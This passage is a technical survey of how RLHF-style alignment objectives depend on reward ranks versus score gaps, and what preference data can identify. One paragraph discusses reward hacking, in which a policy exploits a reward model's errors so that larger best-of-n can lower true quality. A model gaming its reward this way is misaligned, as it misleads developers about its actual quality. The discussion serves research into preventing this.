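Since F^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) · log F), best-of-n is also a tilted policy, with log F in place of r and β = 1/(n − 1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this form and a correction that makes it exact when single outputs have sizeable probabilities. For A, B and C with n = 2, the corrected rewards are −0.69, 0.26 and 0.59. Tilting the reference by these rewards at β = 1 recovers the best-of-2 probabilities of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36.

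The logarithm gives more weight to differences among bad outputs. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to log F, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.69. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n encourages a model to avoid bad outputs more than to produce excellent ones. They train models to imitate the best-of-n policy, and in a summarization experiment they estimate F by counting how many of 16 reference outputs score no higher than the given one. A strictly increasing f leaves that count unchanged, so the estimate also uses only ranks.

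Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous rewards, best-of-n coincides with the tilt on raw scores if and only if r = b + β · (n − 1) · log F for some constant b. The raw score is then a positive affine transform of the log rank. Equivalently, the reference outputs' scores fall below the highest score, b, by amounts that follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1).

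They also prove that the two policies become close for long outputs. The KL divergence between them, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero if each token depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text, the reward is a sum of local rewards, and n grows exponentially with length. This doesn't make the raw tilt a rank-only method, because squaring the total reward breaks the assumption that it is a sum, and the total divergence can keep growing while the per-token divergence shrinks. The required n is also impractically large, since a KL budget of 0.1 per token over 500 tokens means e⁵⁰ samples.

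The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference does not depend on the score gaps either. Beirami and colleagues show that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers have given as its exact value, is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when n draws rarely repeat an output. For A, B and C with n = 2, it gives 0.19, while the true value is 0.14. With two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2, but the formula grows without limit as n rises.

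Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound in a way that shows why it does not depend on f. Any n independent scores can be generated by drawing n exponential random variables and passing each through the same non-decreasing map. The largest score then comes from the largest exponential variable. Passing two distributions through the same map cannot increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between the largest of n exponential variables and a single one is an upper bound on the divergence for every reward.

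Sessa and colleagues conjecture that ignoring the scale of the reward makes their method more robust to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward's errors. Ignoring gaps does help when a reward model inflates the score of an output that is in fact the best, but not when the ranking itself is wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal for win rate when n is well tuned, but finds that it is still open to reward hacking, so a larger n can make results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why. Raising n raises the average of any increasing function of the rank and lowers the average of any decreasing one. If true quality declines among the top-ranked outputs, drawing more samples eventually lowers the quality of the chosen output.

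Adding noise to the scores can make best-of-n depend on score gaps. *ExpBoN* (2026) studies a version that adds exponential noise with a fixed scale λ to each score before picking the highest. Because the scale is fixed, whether the noise reverses the order of two outputs depends on the gap between their scores. As n grows, this version converges exponentially fast to the raw-score tilt with β = λ.

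### Caps on the density ratio

Another way to keep a policy close to the reference is to limit how much more likely any output can become. The policy maximizes expected reward subject to π(y) ≤ c · π_ref(y) for every output y, where c > 1. This cap is appealing for safety because it keeps expected harm to at most c times its level under the reference.

The best policy raises the top-ranked output to its cap, then the next, and continues until the probabilities sum to one. This is because moving probability from a lower-scoring output to a higher-scoring one that is still below its cap always raises the expected score, however small the gap. With c = 2.5, C reaches its cap of 0.5, B takes the remaining 0.5 (its cap is 0.75), and A gets nothing. Replacing r with f(r) changes the size of each increase, but every such move still raises the expected score, so the best policy stays the same.

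This policy is a *quantilizer* with q = 1/c, which means it samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilizers in closed form. Outputs that score above the threshold for the top fraction get 1/q times their base probability, and outputs exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability.

That definition ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, so an order-preserving transform of the expected utilities leaves the quantilizer unchanged. Applying the transform to each outcome's utility before averaging can reorder the lotteries.

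The invariance also depends on setting the threshold as a share of outputs. Beirami and colleagues analyse rewind-and-repeat, which keeps sampling until an output's score reaches a fixed number. With a threshold of 1, it returns B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. Under the transform 1 − exp(−r), no score reaches 1, so the procedure never stops. Applying the same transform to the threshold, making it 1 − exp(−1), would restore the original policy.

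The best policy under a cap on *total variation*, the total amount of probability moved, also depends only on ranks. It moves as much probability as the cap allows from the lowest-ranked outputs to the top one. With a cap of 0.4, the result is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under every strictly increasing f. If total variation is instead a penalty with weight β, score gaps matter, because moving an output's probability to the top one improves the objective only if the output's score is more than β below the top score.

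### KL-regularized win rate

Developers often evaluate a model by how frequently its outputs beat the reference model's. Suppose that the output with the higher score always wins and that ties count as half a win. The chance that output y beats a random reference output is then F⁻(y) plus half of F(y) − F⁻(y), or

q(y) = ( F(y) + F⁻(y) ) / 2

This is the quantile reward with half credit for ties, and it hardly differs from F when single outputs are very unlikely. As Beirami and colleagues show, a policy's win rate is the average of q over its outputs. Maximizing the win rate minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is therefore the usual KL-regularized problem with q in place of r, and the optimum is

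π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(q(y)/β) / Z

For A, B and C, q is 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9. At β = 0.5 the tilted policy is 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39.

The exponential in this policy makes it depend on gaps in q, but f cannot change those gaps because q comes only from comparisons with reference outputs. The scale of q is also fixed between 0 and 1, so β has a stable meaning. At β = 0.5, an increase in win rate from 50% to 60% offsets a KL increase of 0.2. If each output is very unlikely and there are no ties, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so this β always gives a win rate of about 66% and a KL of about 0.15. The thousandfold shrinking of rewards that Razin and colleagues applied to half their prompts would not change this target. The training methods InfAlign and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization build on the same reward.

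Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. For A, B and C, best-of-2 has a win rate of 0.640 at a KL of 0.1406, and the tilted policy above has 0.641 at 0.1400. The policies are less alike, because best-of-2 puts more probability on B than on C and the tilted policy puts more on C than on B. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-n very close to the optimum in an example with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

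All of this assumes that the higher score always wins. If the win probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model, y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), which depends on the score gap, so f can change it. Against the reference, B then wins 57% of the time and C 76%, but squaring the scores changes these figures to 53% and 88%. If the win probabilities come directly from human choices, without a reward model, there is no r to transform.

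Because a win rate ignores score gaps, it doesn't measure how much better the winning outputs are. If every reference output is poor, the best of them still has a quantile reward near 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that win rate can be an insufficient measure of true alignment, and that expected reward is especially relevant for rubric-based scores, whose magnitudes are meant to be interpretable.

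### Smooth penalties and KL budgets

The KL divergence belongs to a large family of penalties of the form

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · φ( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The literature calls them f-divergences; φ avoids a clash with the transform f. The ordinary KL penalty has φ(t) = t · log t, and the forward KL has φ(t) = −log t. When φ is smooth and strictly convex and every output keeps some probability, *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* and *EMA Policy Gradient* both derive an optimum of the form

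π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · (φ′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β )

Here φ′ is the slope of φ, (φ′)⁻¹ is its inverse function, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing t(y) for the ratio π\*(y)/π_ref(y) and subtracting one output's condition from another's removes λ:

φ′(t(y₁)) − φ′(t(y₂)) = ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

For the ordinary KL penalty, this is the log-odds formula. Other penalties of this kind also depend on the score gap, but measure the change in probability on a different scale. So for all of them, adding a constant to the reward leaves the policy unchanged, scaling the reward up has the same effect as lowering β, and every other increasing transform changes the policy once there are three score levels.

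A smooth penalty grows with each increase in an output's probability, and it grows faster as the ratio t rises. The policy therefore stops where the next increase would add more penalty than the score gap adds in reward. A cap imposes no penalty below its limit, so any positive gap raises the probability all the way to that limit.

With some smooth penalties, the policy depends on only some of the score gaps, because low-scoring outputs get zero probability. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* that this happens with Tsallis divergences, a family indexed by α, when α is above 1. The case α = 2 is, up to a factor of two, the Pearson χ² divergence, which has φ(t) = (t − 1)². With that penalty and β = 0.2, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. A's score could be anything up to 0.6 without changing these probabilities. The gap between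 B and C still matters, and squaring the scores moves all the probability to C.

Developers sometimes fix the KL divergence instead of β. The optimum under such a budget is still a tilted policy, as Mroueh explains, but the budget determines β. Doubling every score doubles the β that meets the budget, so the policy stays the same. Positive affine transforms of the scores therefore leave the policy unchanged under a KL budget. If the budget is an average over prompts, this holds only when the transform multiplies scores by the same factor on every prompt, because all prompts share one β.

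Fixing the KL budget doesn't make the method rank-only. The raw-score tilt at β = 1 has a KL of 0.32 and gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With squared scores, meeting the same budget requires a β of about 2.2 and gives 0.23, 0.21 and 0.56. B, which has a higher score than A, is more likely than A under the raw-score tilt but less likely under the squared-score tilt.

### Changing the penalty or transforming the reward

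Replacing the ordinary KL penalty with the forward KL acts like an increasing, convex transform of the reward, and *EMA Policy Gradient* extends this result to any two smooth penalties of the family above. If the generators are φ₁ and φ₂, the reward that gives the same optimum under φ₂ as r does under φ₁ is

r₂ = β · φ₂′( (φ₁′)⁻¹( (r − λ₁)/β ) ) + λ₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two normalizing constants. Both φ₂′ and (φ₁′)⁻¹ are increasing, so the ranking survives and only the gaps change. Relative to the ordinary KL, the forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger penalties act like transforms that stretch the gaps between high scores. The Pearson χ² penalty acts like β · log(1 + (r − λ₁)/(2β)), which compresses them.

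At β = 1, the forward-KL policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57. The ordinary KL penalty would produce the same policy only if the two score gaps were 0.55 and 1.34 instead of 1 and 1. A developer can switch to the forward KL by accident. According to *EMA Policy Gradient*, K3, a common token-by-token estimator of the KL penalty, has the gradient of the forward KL.

The equivalence holds separately for each prompt. The constant λ₁ depends on all the scores and reference probabilities for the prompt, so two prompts generally need different transforms. No single transform would reproduce the change of penalty across a whole dataset.

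The same idea applies beyond penalties, to any policy π whose ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is positive and rises strictly with the score, with tied outputs sharing the same ratio. For such a policy, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is an increasing transform of the score, and tilting the reference by this implied transform gives back π. Best-of-n and the win-rate optimum are both policies of this kind. Such a method uses only ranks exactly when its implied transform stays the same after f changes r. At β = 1, the implied gaps for best-of-2 are 0.96 and 0.33 whether the scores are raw or squared, while for the forward KL, squaring the scores changes the gaps from 0.55 and 1.34 to 0.27 and 2.55.

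*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses an objective that mixes ranks and gaps. It rewards a policy for the highest score among k of its own outputs, minus the KL penalty, which suits a user who will draw several answers and keep the best. For k > 1, the optimum is the same as for ordinary single-output training on the transformed reward

S(r) = k · ∫ F\*(u)^(k−1) du, integrated over all scores u up to r

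where F\*(u) is the share of the optimal policy's outputs that score at most u. In effect, the transform multiplies each gap by k · F\*^(k−1). For k = 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy for A, B and C is 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, so the lower gap shrinks to about half its size and the upper one stays nearly the same. Ranks under the optimal policy determine the multipliers, but the multipliers act on the original gaps, so f doesn't drop out.

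### Reward-proportional sampling

Some methods aim to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward:

p(y) = r(y) / Σ_z r(z)

This target divides probability fairly among several good solutions instead of concentrating it on one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches it by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability during training, which cancels the advantage of outcomes that are already common. The rewards cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive.

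Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 10, so the policy stays the same. Adding a constant changes it. The scores 0, 1 and 2 give A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.33 and 0.67. After adding 1 to each score, the probabilities are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, and after adding 100 they are almost equal. By contrast, the tilted policy at a fixed β changes when the rewards are multiplied by 10 but not when a constant is added.

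Reward-proportional sampling over positive rewards is the same as an exponential tilt on log r with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, because exp(log r) = r. Multiplying r by a positive constant adds a constant to log r, which leaves the target distribution unchanged. No other transform does this, because keeping the ratio of every pair of probabilities requires keeping the ratio of every pair of rewards.

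The reward's zero point therefore needs as much care here as its scale does in KL-regularized training. In the paper's grid experiment, ordinary cells have a reward of 0.1 and the best cells have 2.6, so the target makes a best cell 26 times as likely as an ordinary one. Adding 0.9 to every cell's reward would cut that ratio to 3.5. On the two-dimensional grid, the total absolute difference from the target distribution was 0.003 for the paper's method and 0.028 for GRPO, a standard algorithm for training language models. On the four-dimensional grid the method's advantage was much smaller, 0.00037 against 0.00052.

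Adding a KL penalty removes the invariance to reward scale. The paper describes the penalized version as a compromise between reward-proportional sampling and the reference policy, with β setting the balance. Scaling up the rewards shifts that balance exactly as lowering β would.

### Which transforms each method ignores

The probabilities below are for A, B and C, in that order. "Any increasing transform" means any strictly increasing one. All settings other than the scores stay fixed.

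| Target policy | Transforms it ignores | Scores 0, 1, 2 | Scores 0, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | Any increasing transform | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 |
| Density-ratio cap, c = 2.5 | Any increasing transform | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| KL-regularized win rate (higher score wins), β = 0.5 | Any increasing transform | 0.26, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.26, 0.35, 0.39 |
| KL budget of 0.32 | Positive affine | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.23, 0.21, 0.56 |
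| KL penalty, β = 1 | Adding a constant | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.04, 0.07, 0.89 |
| Forward KL penalty, β = 1 | Adding a constant | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.09, 0.79 |
| Best score among 2 outputs, KL penalty, β = 1 | Adding a constant | 0.26, 0.26, 0.48 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.68 |
| Reward-proportional sampling | Multiplying by a positive constant | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0, 0.20, 0.80 |

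## Checking whether comparison data supports the score gaps

A method that uses score gaps needs data that determine them. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether a data source is good enough for a given use. They consider all the reward functions that would produce the same data, even with unlimited samples. The ambiguity is harmless if all of these functions lead to the same policy, but if two of them lead to different policies, more data of the same kind won't settle which is right.

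Every strictly increasing transform of the true reward fits error-free comparisons within a prompt equally well, so these comparisons can establish the ranking of responses but not the score gaps. The ranking is enough for best-of-n, but the tilted policy also depends on the gaps. In the A, B, C example at β = 1, the tilted policy puts 53% on C when the scores are 0, 1 and 2, but 89% when they are 0, 1 and 4.

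Noisy comparisons can reveal more than a ranking. If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters correctly and each pair gets enough labels, the win frequencies determine every score gap within a prompt. They leave undetermined only a constant added to all of the prompt's scores, which does not affect the tilted policy. The data would then be sufficient if these gaps are the ones training should use.

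### What a Bradley–Terry gap measures

How often raters prefer one output to another may not reflect how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling error to replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Both improvements win almost 100% of the time, so the model gives them equally large score gaps. Conversely, a serious bug that few raters notice would produce only a small gap.

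Comparisons also can't check the choice of formula. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a version in which y₁ beats y₂ with probability u(y₁)/(u(y₁) + u(y₂)), where u is the output's utility. The standard version has exp(r) in place of u. A rater with utility r under the standard version therefore has the same choice probabilities as a rater with utility exp(r) under the other. Collecting more comparisons can't show whether to train on r or on exp(r), and at β = 1 switching from r to exp(r) would raise C's probability from 53% to 98%.

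Comparisons can still refute the model. If 73% of raters prefer B to A and 73% prefer C to B, the model adds the log odds and predicts that 88% prefer C to A. Checking this prediction requires several labels per pair, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain only one. Such data don't provide a win frequency for any single pair, so a reward model can only estimate one by generalizing across similar pairs.

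The comparisons also have to link the outputs, either directly or through other outputs. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if raters never compare outputs from one domain with outputs from another, the data give no basis for comparing scores between the two domains. None of these problems matters for methods that use only ranks. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that for sampling-based optimization, getting the order right is enough even if the predicted probabilities are wrong.

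### Offsets and scales that differ between prompts

Comparisons don't determine what constant is added to the scores, and because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. It has no effect on the score gaps after an affine transform, but it changes them after a non-linear one. Adding 1 to the scores of A, B and C before squaring gives 1, 4 and 9, with gaps of 3 and 5 instead of 1 and 3, and raises C's probability from 89% to 99%.

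With the transform 1 − exp(−r), adding c to every reward on a prompt multiplies the gaps between them by exp(−c), which has the same effect as multiplying β by exp(c). An offset of 3 therefore multiplies the KL penalty on that prompt by about 20. Two reward models that fit the comparisons equally well can produce different policies after the same transform. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference score for each prompt before applying their log-sigmoid transform.

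In practice the offsets contain some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of responses, which preserves the order within every prompt. The subtraction lowered the average human rating of the selected responses for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 4. The largest losses were for two models trained only on pairwise preferences, with a loss that does not constrain the offsets. Even so, these models' offsets apparently contained some information about which prompts had better responses.

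Ratings can supply that information directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without a target for each prompt's mean rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with the target selected responses rated 0.118 points higher. Its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%), so a benchmark that compares only answers to the same prompt would have ranked it below the other model, despite its better selections.

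The scale of the gaps can also vary across prompts. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, so if raters are twice as noisy about poems as about arithmetic, the same difference in utility produces half the score gap for poems. That is equivalent to doubling β on the poetry prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that a single comparison can't identify a prompt's scale. Most prompts in its training data have only one distinct pair, so its method estimates the scale from features shared across prompts.

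*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary by response and shows that comparisons alone then can't separate the mean reward from the noise. It resolves this by asking whether each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and a response passes a threshold of 0 84% of the time and a threshold of 1 50% of the time. Its mean reward must be 1 because it passes the higher threshold half the time. Its standard deviation must be about 1 because it passes the lower threshold, which is 1 below the mean, 84% of the time.

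### Outputs that always win

If every rater prefers y₁ to y₂, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite score gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then never produces y₂, however heavy the KL penalty. This is because the log-odds formula divides the gap by β, and an infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite.

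Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though real populations rarely are. If 80% of people prefer y₁, three labels all favour it with probability 0.51, and a single label is always unanimous. The true gap is log 4, or 1.39, which at β = 1 would multiply the odds of y₁ by 4, but the gap that best fits unanimous labels is infinite.

Reward models do not reach infinite scores, because regularization keeps them from fitting the labels perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the RLHF policy near the reference. But underfitting also makes the fitted gap on a unanimous pair depend partly on training choices, such as how long to train the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

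Their alternative replaces the reward with a function Ψ of the win probability:

E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed distribution of rivals, μ. If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the ordinary tilted policy. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the method is IPO, which is the KL-regularized win rate with human win probabilities. If two outputs are equally common as rivals and one always beats the other, their average win probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, counting a draw against an identical rival as half a win. At β = 1 the odds of the better output then rise by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.65, so the KL penalty again limits how far the policy shifts toward it.

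Soon afterwards, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticized IPO's loss for controlling only the ratio between the probabilities of the two outputs in each training pair. With sparse data, many policies minimize this loss, including some that keep the ratio right but shift nearly all of both outputs' probability to text that appears nowhere in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how IPO's optimum also depends on the rivals each output is compared with. If nearly all the rivals are poor, two good outputs look almost equal because both win almost every time.

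A related problem is judging which gaps have enough data to support them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) includes a three-action simulation in which the dataset covered the best action well but the reference policy favoured a worse one. An earlier method, χ²PO, treated the high reward estimate for the best action as unreliable and chose a worse one, while the paper's own method chose the best action. The reliability of a fitted gap depends on the comparisons used to estimate it, and the reference policy's probabilities do not always show which actions those comparisons cover.

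### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal labels can be inadequate even if every label is correct. They consider a developer with consistent preferences over whole models, and a training algorithm that selects from a set of feasible models using labels of which response is better on each prompt. They show that no such algorithm selects the most preferred feasible model for every possible set of preferences, however many labels it is given.

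Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and Model 2 writes the better cover letter. One developer values the better medical answer at 10 and the better letter at 1, while another has these values reversed. Both would label the responses identically, so any algorithm must choose between the models in the same way for both developers. If it picks Model 1, the second developer gets 1 instead of 10, and if it picks Model 2, the first developer does. A coin toss gives each an average of 5.5, and no rule can guarantee both of them more.

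The conflict disappears if training can produce a model that gives the better answer to both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum argue that limited capacity and the need to stay near the starting model often prevent this. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the overall loss fell.

A KL penalty creates the same trade-off in a milder form. Suppose each prompt has a better and a worse output, equally likely under the reference, and β = 2. With the first developer's values, the optimal policy gives the better medical answer 99.3% of the time and the better letter 62% of the time, with KL divergences of 0.65 and 0.03. The second developer's values swap these figures, and ordinal labels can't determine which prompt should get the larger divergence.

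The theorem assumes that labels always match the true ordering, so it doesn't rule out learning the gaps from inconsistent labels. Learning them this way would require the noise to be related to value in a known way, and the spelling and medical examples cast doubt on that.

### How choices among lotteries fix the gaps

Economists solved a version of this problem in the 1940s, when von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to measure utility from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. Then

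u(B) = p · u(C) + (1 − p) · u(A)

A person with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise when p = 1/2. With utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the person is indifferent when p = 1/4. Ordinary comparisons between the three outputs would be the same in both cases. If a person's choices between lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions, enough of those choices determine the utilities up to a positive affine transform.

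Whitfill and Slocum extend this to language models through later work by Anscombe, Aumann and Kreps. A model assigns each prompt a lottery over responses, just as an action in that theory assigns each state of the world a lottery over outcomes. Suppose two reward functions rank all models in the same order by total expected reward. One total must then be an increasing function g of the other. Because mixing two models mixes their totals in the same proportions,

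g(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λ · g(s) + (1 − λ) · g(t)

for any totals s and t and any λ between 0 and 1. This forces g to be a straight line. The two rewards can therefore differ only by one positive multiplier, common to all prompts, and a separate constant for each prompt. The tilted policy ignores the constants, and a change of β absorbs the multiplier, so preferences between whole models would settle everything except the strength of the penalty.

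Independence, one of the consistency conditions, requires that the value of a response not depend on what else the model might have produced. This rules out valuing variety for its own sake, so the condition fails for a user who wants ten different answers.

### Collecting cardinal ratings

Asking people to choose between whole models is expensive, so Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per example than choosing a winner. The payments were hypothetical, and using them as utility assumes that each dollar is worth the same to a labeller. The method also divides each labeller's values by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale.

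These values had lighter tails than the logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum treat as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is indirect, because the model requires only the noise around each gap to be logistic and allows the gaps themselves to have any distribution. In a more direct test, they asked labellers which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO on ordinary labels. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

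The advantage was less uniform when a full language model was fine-tuned on the real data. Both methods favoured the better response about equally often (51.6% for payments and 51.1% for DPO). Weighting each example by its payment widened the difference to 56.7% for payments against 52.8% for DPO, but DPO was ahead on style, 66.7% to 55.6%. This would be expected if the payments redirect training towards important prompts without making the model better at distinguishing good responses from bad. The evidence supports collecting cardinal data, but ordinary comparisons were enough for most of the three-prompt choices.

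A cheaper option is to ask raters how strong each preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits these graded labels by learning thresholds on the reward difference. On held-out data, the fitted model's predictions fell within one level of the rater's label about 85% of the time. If raters say that C is much better than B and B is only slightly better than A, that is evidence for scoring A, B and C as 0, 1, 4 rather than 0, 1, 2. But equal steps in grade need not be equal steps in value. Whitfill and Slocum make the same objection to five-point scales, on which a 5 need not be five times as good as a 1.

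### Unlimited comparisons without noise

Zhao and colleagues ask how close an algorithm can get to the best policy if it can request any comparison any number of times and always receives a correct answer. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of m strategies, such as answering directly or double-checking each step, and post-training as changing only which strategy the model uses for each query. There are far more queries than strategies, and the model can't distinguish every query, so it must treat many of them alike.

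They prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm, some utility function makes the best achievable average utility at least order √m times the trained model's. This holds even if each query's utilities sum to 1 across the strategies. The proof divides queries into groups that any version of the model would treat almost alike, then chooses utilities so that each group needs a different strategy. The choice of utilities comes from voting theory, with queries as voters and strategies as candidates.

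The table shows a case of the kind they describe, in which the model must use one strategy for all three queries.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total, although it never comes first. Standard RLHF orders the strategies by Borda count, a voting rule that here gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second, so the direct strategy wins by 4 points to the cautious strategy's 3. A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem, because every comparison would stay the same if the cautious strategy were worth only 0.1 on each query, and the direct strategy would then have the highest total.

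Zhao and colleagues suggest that this explains why RLHF has been weak at teaching models to backtrack (stop and correct their own reasoning). For 50 maths and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Because both answers were always correct, the experiment shows the drawback of backtracking without its benefit. Data that included failed direct answers would contain some preferences for backtracking.

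Noise in the labels doesn't necessarily help. When labels follow the u(y₁)/(u(y₁) + u(y₂)) version of the Bradley–Terry model, Zhao and colleagues prove a worse bound, of order m, for utilities that need not sum to 1. Only ratios of utilities within a query affect such labels, so multiplying all of one query's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change any comparison but makes that query far more important. If r = log u, this multiplication adds a constant to r for that query, which is the per-prompt offset again.

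These are worst cases, and a few cardinal ratings can prevent them. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result showing that a number of cardinal queries proportional to log² m keeps the loss within a constant factor. They also suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, which works only where a coarse notion of success is enough.

### Averaging over users who disagree

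So far each prompt has had one set of utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies users whose utilities differ. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(κ · (u(x) − u(y))), where a larger κ (β in the paper) means more consistent choices. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Averaging requires a common scale for all users. Expected-utility theory doesn't provide one, because it fixes each person's utility only up to an affine transform.

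They prove that if each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about κ/2 when κ is large. Suppose κ = 5 and 9.2% of users assign utility 1 to output a and 0 to everything else. The other users assign 0 to a and 0.04 to every other output. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority leans only slightly against it, so every pair of outputs splits 50/50, although a has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other output. If a is one of many outputs, no method can identify a from these comparisons.

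Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. It achieves this bound of about κ/2 with or without a KL limit. RLHF's distortion is at least about κ and at most of order κ² without a KL limit, but can grow exponentially in κ with one.

The exponential case uses three outputs and κ = 10. Almost all users assign a utility of 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c, while 0.02% assign 1 to b and 0 to the others. Nearly every comparison involves c. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a beats c, so the fitted reward ranks b above a, although a's average utility is 500 times higher. This error matters because the policy cannot choose c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. The reference policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit is too tight to change that, but loose enough to let the policy move all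 its probability from a to b.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF that clips the reward. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of outputs that people compared and the distribution the reference policy produces. In a representative regime, the distortion is of order κ · B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the log ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions match, the distortion is of order κ, which is optimal up to a constant. In the three-output example, B is very large because c dominates the comparisons but the reference policy almost never produces it.

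The reply makes RLHF look much safer for developers who collect comparisons of their own starting model's outputs. It is less reassuring for developers who reuse comparisons of other models' outputs. Some of the loss remains even when the distributions match.

### Accuracy, variance and the speed of training

Measuring a reward model's accuracy would not reveal any of the problems above that preserve the order of outputs. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy also fails to predict how fast training raises the expected reward. The time needed to raise it by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward's variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Multiplying all scores by 0.001 therefore raises this lower bound by a factor of 100.

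They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at improving the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate model can succeed because it only needs to give a high score to one good output that the policy already produces fairly often. The best reward model also depends on the starting policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely outputs but nearly equal scores to another's.

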